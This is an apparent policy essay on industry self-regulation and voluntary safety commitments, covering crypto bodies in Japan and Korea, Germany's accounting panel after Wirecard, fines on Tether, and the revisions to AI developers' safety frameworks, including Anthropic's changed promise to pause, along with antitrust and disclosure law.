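The FSA also acted quickly. On November 10, 2022, the day before the bankruptcy filing, it ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in Japan. It could order the assets kept in Japan only because FTX Japan also had a license to sell derivatives. The payments law gave it no such power over ordinary crypto exchanges until parliament added one in June 2025, so customers of an exchange without a derivatives license might have fared worse.

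FTX Japan was also solvent by its own figures, with net assets of about ¥10 billion ($74 million) at the end of September 2022, so segregation may not be the only reason its customers were protected. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the segregation rules had made it difficult for the parent company to spend the Japanese customers' money. In either case, the association did very little to protect customers, and its best-known decision about FTX was to approve the company's token.

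### Which proposals Japan made law

By October 2025, Japanese customers had more than 13 million accounts at registered exchanges, holding over ¥5 trillion. The Financial System Council's working group concluded that rules written mainly for payments no longer suited a product that people bought as an investment. It was also unhappy with the results of self-regulation. Only the association's rules required exchanges to publish information about tokens, and the descriptions were often unclear or did not match the tokens' code.

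The working group responded in December 2025 by proposing that generally applicable rules move from the association's rulebook into law, while the association kept the rules that had to change quickly with technology. It also recommended that an independent committee or organization take over the association's token reviews, that employees on loan from member firms take no part in individual reviews, and that the association's own officers and staff not trade or hold crypto. The association would need more staff and higher membership fees to make these changes. An FSA summary table, *Overall Framework for Information Provision Regulations*, notes beside the association's name that "substantial enhancement of organizational frameworks is necessary".

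Parliament passed the new law on July 15, 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Boost Crypto Assets Regulation* (2026). It moves crypto trading from the payments law to the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, which covers shares and other investments. The following comparison uses PwC's guide to the new law, *暗号資産に係る 2026 年金商法等改正法の成立* (2026), and the FSA's slides explaining the bill, *金融商品取引法及び資金決済に関する法律の一部を改正する法律案 説明資料* (2026).

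| Recommendation, December 2025 | Outcome, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Move general rules on screening tokens and monitoring trades into law | Enacted as a duty to have proper systems, with details left to government orders |
| Make issuers and exchanges publish information on tokens | Enacted, with fines, prison terms and liability to investors for false statements |
| Make exchanges hold reserves to repay customers after a theft | Enacted |
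| Ban insider trading in crypto | Enacted |
| Give token reviews to an independent committee | Not among the provisions that PwC or the FSA describes |
| Keep staff on loan from members out of individual reviews | Not among those provisions |
| Raise the association's fees and staffing | Not among those provisions |

Parliament therefore enacted most of the duties for exchanges and left the association's own reform to later rules or to the association itself. PwC expects much of the detail to come from government orders, supervisory guidelines and self-regulatory rules. This approach is reasonable for fees and staffing but less so for independence, because an association funded by its members' fees may be slow to limit their influence. As the association's supervisor, the FSA still has to press for that reform.

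The FSA's slides mention one new job for self-regulatory bodies. The government can appoint one to return customers' assets if a firm closes and leaves nobody in charge. The same bill created a profession of outside checkers for companies' climate and sustainability reports. The FSA chose to inspect these checkers itself "for the time being" rather than leave inspections to a self-regulatory body. Eight years after Coincheck, the FSA was still using self-regulation but did not treat it as the default.

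The crypto provisions take effect within a year of the law's promulgation, so there is no record yet of how well the new division works.

### South Korea's alliance without a law

South Korea tried a similar idea with no legal backing. When TerraUSD and Luna collapsed in May 2022, the country's exchanges stopped trading in Luna on different days, and some customers kept buying a token that other exchanges had already judged unsafe. Politicians demanded a common response, and in June the five exchanges that could accept Korean won (Upbit, Bithumb, Coinone, Korbit and Gopax) formed the Digital Asset eXchange Alliance, or DAXA.

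DAXA's first big case was Wemix, a token from the games company Wemade. In October 2022, the alliance found that about 30% more Wemix was in circulation than Wemade had told the exchanges. Buyers had relied on the wrong figure, and extra supply tends to push a token's price down. In November, the four members that listed Wemix announced that they would drop it, and its price fell by about 70%. Wemade challenged the delisting in court and lost on December 7, the day before it took effect.

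The members gave up trading fees on a popular token when they delisted Wemix, and at first they kept to the decision. But in February 2023, about ten weeks later, Coinone listed Wemix again. A joint delisting gives each exchange a reason to relist, because the first to do so gets all the customers who want to trade the token. DAXA later set a minimum waiting period before relisting. When Gopax listed Wemix before that period was over, the alliance temporarily suspended Gopax's voting rights, which was a mild penalty for a company that was gaining business by breaking the rule.

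DAXA was therefore much tougher on Wemade, an outsider, than on its own members. It could ruin a token but had no power to inspect or close an exchange. In 2023, a Korean court jailed two former Coinone employees for taking bribes to list tokens. Prosecutors, not DAXA, had uncovered the scheme.

The Wemix case also raised a competition law problem. Wemade complained that a few dominant exchanges had acted together to shut it out of the market. The exchanges could answer that they were protecting investors, and the court accepted their reasons. But without a statute or a supervisor to approve its decisions, the alliance had to defend each joint delisting on its own.

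South Korea's law on protecting users of virtual assets took effect on July 19, 2024. It requires exchanges to keep customers' money with a bank, hold at least 80% of customers' tokens offline, and carry insurance or reserves against theft, and it lets government inspectors check them. The law gave DAXA no powers of its own, but that month, with the regulators' support, the alliance wrote common standards for reviewing tokens, and members began re-examining more than 1,300 listed tokens. DAXA's role is more modest than JVCEA's, and probably a better fit for a group of five competitors.

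### Germany's private accounting panel

Germany's Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel was a private body backed by a public supervisor, but it still missed the fraud at Wirecard. Business and accounting associations founded the panel, which began work in 2005, and a levy on listed companies paid for it. About 15 examiners checked roughly 100 companies' accounts a year. A company could refuse to cooperate, but the financial regulator BaFin could then take over and use its legal powers. BaFin could also step in if it doubted the panel's findings.

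On most points, the panel was better designed than ADAM or DAXA. It covered every listed company, had a secure income, and did not depend on the goodwill of the companies it examined. It regularly found errors, and companies usually accepted its findings.

In February 2019, after press reports of fraud at Wirecard, BaFin asked the panel to examine the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. German newspapers later reported that the panel had given the job mainly to one examiner. The panel still hadn't finished the examination sixteen months later, when Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was probably missing.

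The panel's president, Edgar Ernst, argued that its job was to check whether accounts followed the rules and that it had neither the powers nor the staff to investigate crime. He described the law fairly, since the panel worked from documents that companies gave it voluntarily and could not search an office or compel a bank to answer. But a panel that suspected a large fraud could have returned the case to BaFin and asked it to use its stronger powers. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the episode in November 2020 and found that BaFin and the panel had different ideas about which of them should act on signs of fraud, so each could believe that the other was responsible.

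Within days of Wirecard's insolvency, the German government gave notice to end the panel's contract. Since January 2022, BaFin alone has examined companies' accounts, with new powers to search premises and demand information from third parties. It has shown some sign of a tougher approach. In August 2022, it found that the property company Adler had overvalued a project in Düsseldorf by as much as €233 million. But one case does not show that BaFin would have caught Wirecard, and BaFin had itself handled Wirecard badly.

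### What such a body needs

Compulsory membership matters most for firms that expect to break the rules, because they will otherwise stay out or leave. Membership is compulsory in effect in Japan, since an exchange outside the association needs equivalent rules to stay registered. A body also needs enough staff and an income that its members cannot cut when they dislike a decision. Inadequate funding or staffing partly explains both JVCEA's trouble in 2021 and the use of a single examiner on Wirecard. The sums need not be large. An annual levy of 0.01% on the ¥5 trillion in Japanese customers' accounts would raise ¥500 million.

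Independence means the people who decide a case do not work for the firm involved or its competitors. Inspection powers let the body look for evidence that a firm would rather not provide. A public supervisor can overrule the body or take over cases too big for it, but Germany's experience shows that the two must agree in advance on when the supervisor should step in.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI has to an industry association of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

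| | JVCEA | DAXA | German panel | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all firms | Yes, in effect | No, only those that join | Yes, all listed companies | No, only those that join |
| Income | Members' fees, too low in 2021 | Members' fees | Compulsory levy | Members' fees |
| Staff | Too few in 2021, some on loan from members | Small office | About 15 examiners | Small office |
| Independence | Weak | Members decide | Fairly strong | Member companies govern it |
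| Inspection | Yes | No | Only if the company cooperated | No |
| Public supervisor | FSA | None | BaFin | None |

The Forum has never claimed to be a regulator, and it would fail by nearly every measure if judged as one. It publishes technical guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025, it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information on weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and worrying new capabilities. Companies are more likely to share this information with a body that cannot punish them, so they might share less if the Forum gained an inspector's powers.

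If one of the six broke a promise by releasing a model above its own risk threshold, the others could complain privately or in public, but the Forum has no published procedure for investigating the case and no penalty short of ending its membership. A developer that expected trouble could leave, and its customers would probably not notice.

Funding would be the easiest problem to solve. A body with an annual budget of $50 million would cost each of six members a little over $8 million, far less than they spend on training a leading model. Independence is harder because there are so few companies. JVCEA has about 40 members, so a panel can usually include people with no stake in a case. With six members, every company on the panel competes directly with the accused and would gain if the accused's model were never released. The panel might judge the accused unfairly, or members might go easy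 on one another because each expects to be the next one accused.

### An SRO for American crypto

Timothy Massad, a former CFTC chairman, and the Harvard law professor Howell Jackson proposed a crypto SRO in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. Their Brookings Institution paper was called *How to improve regulation of crypto today—without congressional action—and make the industry pay for it*. American regulators had spent years arguing over whether particular tokens were securities, which the SEC regulates, or commodities, where the CFTC has a smaller role, and exchanges used the uncertainty to avoid both agencies.

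Massad and Jackson suggested that the two agencies jointly create and oversee an SRO. Trading platforms would follow one set of rules on customers' assets, conflicts of interest and market manipulation, whichever kind of token they sold. Industry fees would cover the cost. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers must join if they deal with the public. FINRA examines and fines its members, while the SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

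An obvious objection to the proposal is that Bankman-Fried was then the industry's favorite witness in Washington, and FTX would probably have been a leading member of the new body, as it was of ADAM. But the SEC and the CFTC would have had to approve the body's rules and supervise its inspections. This oversight would have exposed FTX only if the inspectors had asked the questions about Alameda that FTX's auditors left out.

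The agencies also probably could not have made exchanges join without a new law. FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, so an American SRO might never have covered it. Massad later supported legislation requiring any platform that traded bitcoin or ether to meet basic standards. Almost every exchange trades both, so few could have avoided the requirement. This approach solves the problem for exchanges in the United States, but it needs Congress to act, and the original plan was attractive because it did not.

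### Supervised self-regulation for AI

Some proposals would apply the FINRA model, known as supervised self-regulation, to AI. Developers above a certain size would have to join an industry body that writes detailed safety rules and inspects its members. A government agency would approve the rules and could impose its own. Supporters point out that the companies know far more than any agency about how to test their models, and that an association can update a rule in weeks, while a law might take years.

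Government backing would also help with competition law. If five developers agreed to block a sixth company's model, a court might well see an illegal boycott. American law gives securities SROs more leeway because the SEC supervises them. An AI body without such a supervisor would be in DAXA's position and would have to defend every joint decision as the act of a group of competitors.

Government backing also brings limits. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought the Constitution likely forbids a private body to put a company out of business on its own authority. An American AI association could therefore investigate quickly, but an agency would probably have to confirm any order that kept a company out of the market. That seems a sensible safeguard if the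 agency has people who can review such an order within days.

The larger worry is capture, since the companies' own experts would write the rules. The working group in Japan addressed this by separating the tasks. Applied to AI, developers' engineers could help write testing methods, while people who do not work for any developer would decide whether a company had passed. The idea is good, but Japan has not yet put that separation into law, so there are no results to judge.

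### Competing private regulators

Other proposals would use several private regulators instead of a single industry body. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the basic idea. The government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private organizations that can show they know how to achieve them. Each company must buy its regulation from one of these organizations. A regulator loses its license if its clients miss the targets.

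Later versions call these bodies independent verification organizations, and usually make joining voluntary but offer a reward for it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed protecting developers certified by a licensed body from some lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, took a similar approach. Ball argued that courts set technical standards slowly and inconsistently, and that developers would accept demanding rules in exchange for legal certainty.

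These organizations would be more independent of the industry than an association that the developers govern. They would still need customers, and that need led Gujarat's auditors to report false readings. If two licensed bodies compete, developers will tend to choose the one known to be easier. Supporters reply that the government can withdraw a license, so a lax body risks its whole business to keep one client. That is a real deterrent, but Gujarat could also disqualify its auditors, and false readings were still common. The government might do better to assign the verifier itself, or at least to stop developers from changing verifiers soon after a bad report.

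Legal protection would also weaken certified developers' incentive to be careful where no rule applies, because they would have less fear of being sued. It would resemble the indemnity clauses that made Prager Metis's clients responsible for its mistakes. Narrower protection would preserve more of that incentive. For example, a certificate could count as evidence of reasonable care that an injured person may try to rebut, and a developer that had misled its verifier would lose the benefit.

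The hardest problem for Hadfield and Clark's version is measuring outcomes. It could work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for the government to compare one regulator's clients with another's. It works less well for the disasters that safety frameworks mainly address. Suppose a lax regulator's clients had a 1% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a strict regulator's clients had a 0.1% chance. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 90% for the lax regulator and 99% for the strict one, so both would most likely have a perfect record.

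The government could not wait for results like these before withdrawing a license. It would have to judge the verifiers' work directly, by repeating some of their tests and reading the evidence behind their certificates. It would need its own engineers and access to the models to do this, so a private verifier would save it less work than the proposals suggest.

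## Penalties for broken promises and freedom to rewrite them

Losing a license is one penalty for a company that breaks its word. Any penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by breaking it. A company that cares only about money will keep a costly promise when

C < (p × F) + T

- C is the cost of keeping the promise, meaning the profit or competitive lead the company gives up.
- p is the chance that somebody catches the company breaking the promise and punishes it.
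- F is the size of the punishment in money.
- T is the value of the trust the company can expect to lose among customers, investors and staff, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.

Many managers keep promises simply because they made them. The condition matters for those who need another reason, and it helps identify where a particular promise is weak.

### What Tether's fine could deter

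The CFTC fined Tether $41 million in October 2021 for false statements about its reserves. More than $69.3 billion of Tether's tokens existed at the time, according to FinTech Futures' *CFTC hits Tether with $41m fine for ‘misleading’ stablecoin claims*. The fine was about six cents per $100 of tokens. If Tether earned 1% a year on its reserves, about three weeks' interest would have covered it.

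That comparison is a little unfair, because Tether was much smaller when it misled people. On the day of its 2017 review it had 442.5 million tokens in circulation, and $41 million would have been 9% of that. A manager who foresaw the fine in 2017 might have taken it seriously. But by the time Tether paid, it had more than 150 times as many tokens in circulation, and its false assurances may have helped it grow by calming customers when rumors spread. A fine fixed in dollars does little to deter a company that expects to be far larger by the time it pays.

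Tether's decision to send Bitfinex $625 million in November 2018, despite promising full reserves, is a better test of the condition. Tether and Bitfinex later paid New York another $18.5 million (Fortune, 2021), bringing the legal penalties to $59.5 million. Even if the owners had been certain of paying that, they would have gained from breaking the promise if rescuing the exchange was worth more than $59.5 million to them. With a 50% chance of being caught, the rescue would have had to be worth only about $30 million. The legal penalties were probably too small to make this promise worth keeping, so the rest of the deterrent had to come from the risk of losing trust.

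A small penalty had already failed to deter Bitfinex. In June 2016, the CFTC fined it $75,000 and ordered it to stop offering ordinary Americans certain trades with borrowed money. In 2021, the CFTC found that it had violated that order and fined it $1.5 million.

### Which penalties arrived, and when

When a company breaks a promise, its peers can expel it, its customers can leave, or it can face legal action over its false statements. In crypto, all three penalties came late or not at all.

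| Penalty | Case | Misconduct began | Penalty came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion by peers | FTX | 2019 | Never; its American arm resigned from one trade group the day before bankruptcy |
| Customers leaving | FTX | 2019 | November 2022 |
| Legal action | Tether | June 2016 | February and October 2021 |
| Legal action | Sam Bankman-Fried | 2019 | Conviction in November 2023 |

Expulsion was the least effective penalty. FTX's executives sat on the board of the Association for Digital Asset Markets, and South Korea's exchange alliance punished a disobedient member by suspending its voting rights.

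FTX's customers reacted much more harshly once they understood the danger, and their withdrawals brought the company down within days. But it took them more than three years to learn of the danger, and the penalty fell on them too, since those who were slow to withdraw could not get their money out. Most of Tether's customers stayed. Tether might have grown even faster with a clean record, but there is little sign that lost trust hurt it much.

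The only penalties Tether received came from legal action, which was slow. The CFTC fined it $41 million more than five years after the start of its false statements, which the agency found ran from at least June 2016 to February 2019. Delay makes a fine cheaper, because a company that can earn 20% a year on its money needs to set aside only about $16.5 million to pay $41 million five years later.

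The CFTC can raise the chance of catching a company by paying whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. On a $41 million penalty, that would be between $4.1 million and $12.3 million, which gives an employee who has seen the bank statements a good reason to report the company.

Fear of losing customers probably restrains an AI developer less than it restrains an exchange. FTX's customers lost their own savings, whereas most of the people harmed by a biological attack would never have used the model that helped to plan it. If a developer neglects its safeguards against such misuse, its customers may not notice, or may even like a model that refuses fewer requests.

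Staff may matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits choose the company because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company, but his account is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily move. A developer that dropped a well-known promise could lose people it cannot quickly replace.

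Fines would need to be very large to have the same effect. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, it would take in enough to cover Tether's $41 million fine in a little over five hours. The first fines available under the new state AI laws are even smaller.

### A model of safety pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to model developers who can sign a safety pledge and face a penalty for breaking it. Two developers race to build a powerful AI system over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer works either safely at speed 1 or unsafely at speed 1.5, and working safely costs 1 unit. The two share 4 units of income per round in proportion to their speeds, so a safe developer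 facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 units after costs, while its rival earns 2.4. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. An unsafe winner may cause a disaster, in which case it loses everything it has earned.

The prize is so large that the income in each round hardly matters. The outcome therefore depends on the speed of unsafe work, s, and the risk of disaster, r:

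1. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only if they avoid a disaster. The pair does better working safely when r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% when s is 1.5.
2. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and it comes s times as fast.
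3. If developers copy whoever earns the most, safe work therefore spreads only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%.

Between 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off working safely, but competition pushes them into unsafe work.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pledge before the race. The pledge binds them only if both agree. If either then works unsafely, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty.

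When developers in the model could sign pledges, honest risk-takers who refused to sign dominated at low risk. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers signed, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risks, developers worked safely without a pledge. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had signed, produced worse results at low risk because it suppressed risk-taking that paid off for both developers. The option to refuse helped because it identified the risk-takers, so safe developers did not have to put themselves at a disadvantage against them.

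But the penalty had to be effective. In some runs where punishing a cheat slowed the punisher a lot, some developers signed the pledge and then broke it. King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry describes a real code that had no sanctions and attracted dirtier firms.

The model's assumptions favor pledges. Developers notice every breach, so p is close to 1. In the main runs, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes it slower than a developer that keeps its word. When Han and colleagues halved the penalty in the version with an outside institution, the pledge prevented less unsafe work in the middle range. In reality, no AI company can slow a competitor this way.

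The model also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. It treats unsafe work as the better outcome even at a 30% chance of disaster, because the developers lose only their winnings. That may suit a race to launch a new app, but the acceptable risk would be far lower for a disaster that kills people outside the two companies. The model supports pledges with real penalties, but its case for leaving risk-takers alone does not apply to catastrophic risks.

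### Anthropic's promise to pause

The pledges in the model also stay fixed during the race. A company that publishes its own safety framework can usually rewrite it, so it can drop a promise without breaking it.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The early versions required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

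Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" in the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The changelog in that document records how the policy developed:

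| Version | Selected change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests by the time models reach the current level |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders, not only those working for a state |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
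| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these changes weakened the policy, while the new powers for the trust strengthened it. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The 2024 change shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company revised a commitment because it learned something or because the revision was convenient. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and then doubled the interval. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. But a deadline puts little pressure on a company that can respond to missing it by extending it. The promise to define tests in advance disappeared in March 2025, two months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic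 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that, with this release, the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research:

1. Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
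2. All of its competitors with such models can make that strong argument. Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These promises do not cover a close race between Anthropic and other developers in which at least one competitor is careless. Pausing would set Anthropic back the most in that situation, and the policy does not require it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

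A requirement for senior approval partly fills the gap. Normally, the chief executive and one other officer decide. But if Anthropic decides that the industry's risks are high and goes ahead largely because its own models add little to them, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report. That report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had clauses about competitors before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, barred the company from deploying any model it still rated high-risk after adding safeguards. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep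 its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was never quite absolute either, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

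The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint prevents little harm if a similar model is already available without safeguards. But every developer can make the same argument. If three companies are each about to finish a model above their own risk thresholds, each can point to the other two and go ahead. All three models then reach the public without adequate safeguards, although no company has broken its word. OpenAI's version is better protected against this because it applies only after another company has released a model.

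### Learning or retreat

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped.

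One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for future models alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic could have defined these safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Openly weakening the promise does seem better than keeping its strong wording and quietly loosening the definitions.

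The old policy did lead Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025, including automatic filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. Other developers also adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Critics focus on what people understood the promise to be. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

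Anthropic's board approved the change under the policy's own rules, so the company did not violate the policy as written. But anyone who joined Anthropic or publicly defended it because of the pause commitment relied on something the company later withdrew. The critics' complaint is strongest if employees did describe the policy as binding without mentioning that Anthropic could change it.

The reasons for the rewrite should be judged separately. A company that discovers its tests are ambiguous should change the tests, but that doesn't explain why it should stop promising to pause when it cannot show that a model is safe. Competition explains that change. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic could have foreseen fast competitors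 in 2023, and a promise to pause is only valuable if it holds when competitors are fast. Anthropic also says in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, has not yet arisen.

Public goals have partly replaced the old commitment, and there is some evidence that they work. Anthropic planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. It met this goal in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That is an achievement, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting it did not require holding back a product.

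On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with their development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had withdrawn its promise to pause only nine months earlier. Mowshowitz had read its October filing to investors as a sign that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, so the pause was more than some close observers expected. It suggests that a company can show restraint without a binding promise. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and pausing general release does not by itself stop the company from training stronger models or using them in-house.

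A notice period could let companies revise their promises as they learn, while making it harder to drop inconvenient ones. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect. It could instead apply stricter rules immediately, delay weaker ones by six months, and never apply the weaker ones to a model already in training. A company could then not avoid an expensive pause by changing the text that week.

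Under other parts of the policy, employees can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These measures raise p, the chance that a breach is caught, but they cannot make a company keep a promise it has withdrawn.

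### Joint promises and competition law

Joint promises can solve part of the problem because restraint costs a developer less when its competitors also hold back. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $3 billion if its competitors went ahead, because many customers would switch, but only $500 million if they all waited. If the developer expects breaking its promise to cost $1 billion in penalties and lost trust, it will keep the promise only if its competitors wait too.

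However, American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and safety is hard to use as a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of customers. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown on September 12, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs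 described intense pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. To win, they will have to show that the executives agreed to act together and did not merely express similar opinions, which could be difficult if the public statements are their only evidence. Even if the suit fails, it may discourage the private, detailed talks that a real agreement would need.

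Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested in the September essay that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work could begin without an exemption or a new law. Both may be right, but about different kinds of promises. Companies can usually share information about security flaws or develop common tests without much legal risk, because each remains free to decide when to release a model. An agreement not to release carries much more legal risk, but it would also do the most to relieve the pressure.

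Competitor clauses could partly solve this problem. If every leading developer separately promised to match the others' safety, they could all become more careful without meeting. But if each company waits for clear evidence that its competitors are already careful, none has to move first. A plaintiff might also call a detailed public offer an invitation to collude. The successful pledges in Han and colleagues' model were agreements between competitors, sometimes enforced by the competitors themselves, so similar pledges between AI companies would be legally safer with a government's explicit approval.

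### When a false safety statement is illegal

Companies generally have no legal duty to keep promises they make to the public, but a false statement can be illegal even if the company made it voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. States have similar laws.

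The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook agreed in 2012 to stop misleading users about privacy, then paid $5 billion in 2019, more than a hundred times Tether's fine, after the FTC accused it of violating that order. Facebook had made the original promises voluntarily, so voluntary statements can lead to serious penalties if an agency pursues them for long enough.

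The FTC has also limited companies' freedom to rewrite such promises. In 2004, it settled with Gateway Learning, which had told customers it would not share their personal information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. A company could change its promise to future customers, but those who had already handed over their data were entitled to the old terms. This rule is much harder to apply to a safety framework, because the people the framework protects have usually given the developer nothing in return for the promise.

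Statements about the past or present carry the most legal risk for an AI developer. If a developer reported a test it never ran, or claimed a filter was active when it had been switched off, someone could check the claim against its records. A stated goal such as "We aim to lead the industry in safety" would be very hard to prove false.

Anthropic has faced an additional risk since it went public on November 19, 2026, in a share sale that the Associated Press covered in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the draft prospectus, presents safety as central to the company. Anthropic tells investors on the cover that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other affected people and the responsible development of AI. It also explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally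 elects the directors who will form a majority of the board.

American law treats a prospectus more strictly than a blog post. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, investors who bought shares from the offering can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For a false statement elsewhere, such as in a system card, investors usually have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result.

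Anthropic has given investors ample warning. Its SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) reports that one is that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing still understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If so, investors will find it harder to argue later that Anthropic misled them by putting profits first.

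General warnings do not protect a company that hides a specific problem. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for repeating its usual risk warnings without disclosing a security flaw it had already found in its social network, Google+. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it warned that its safeguards might fail when it knew they already had.

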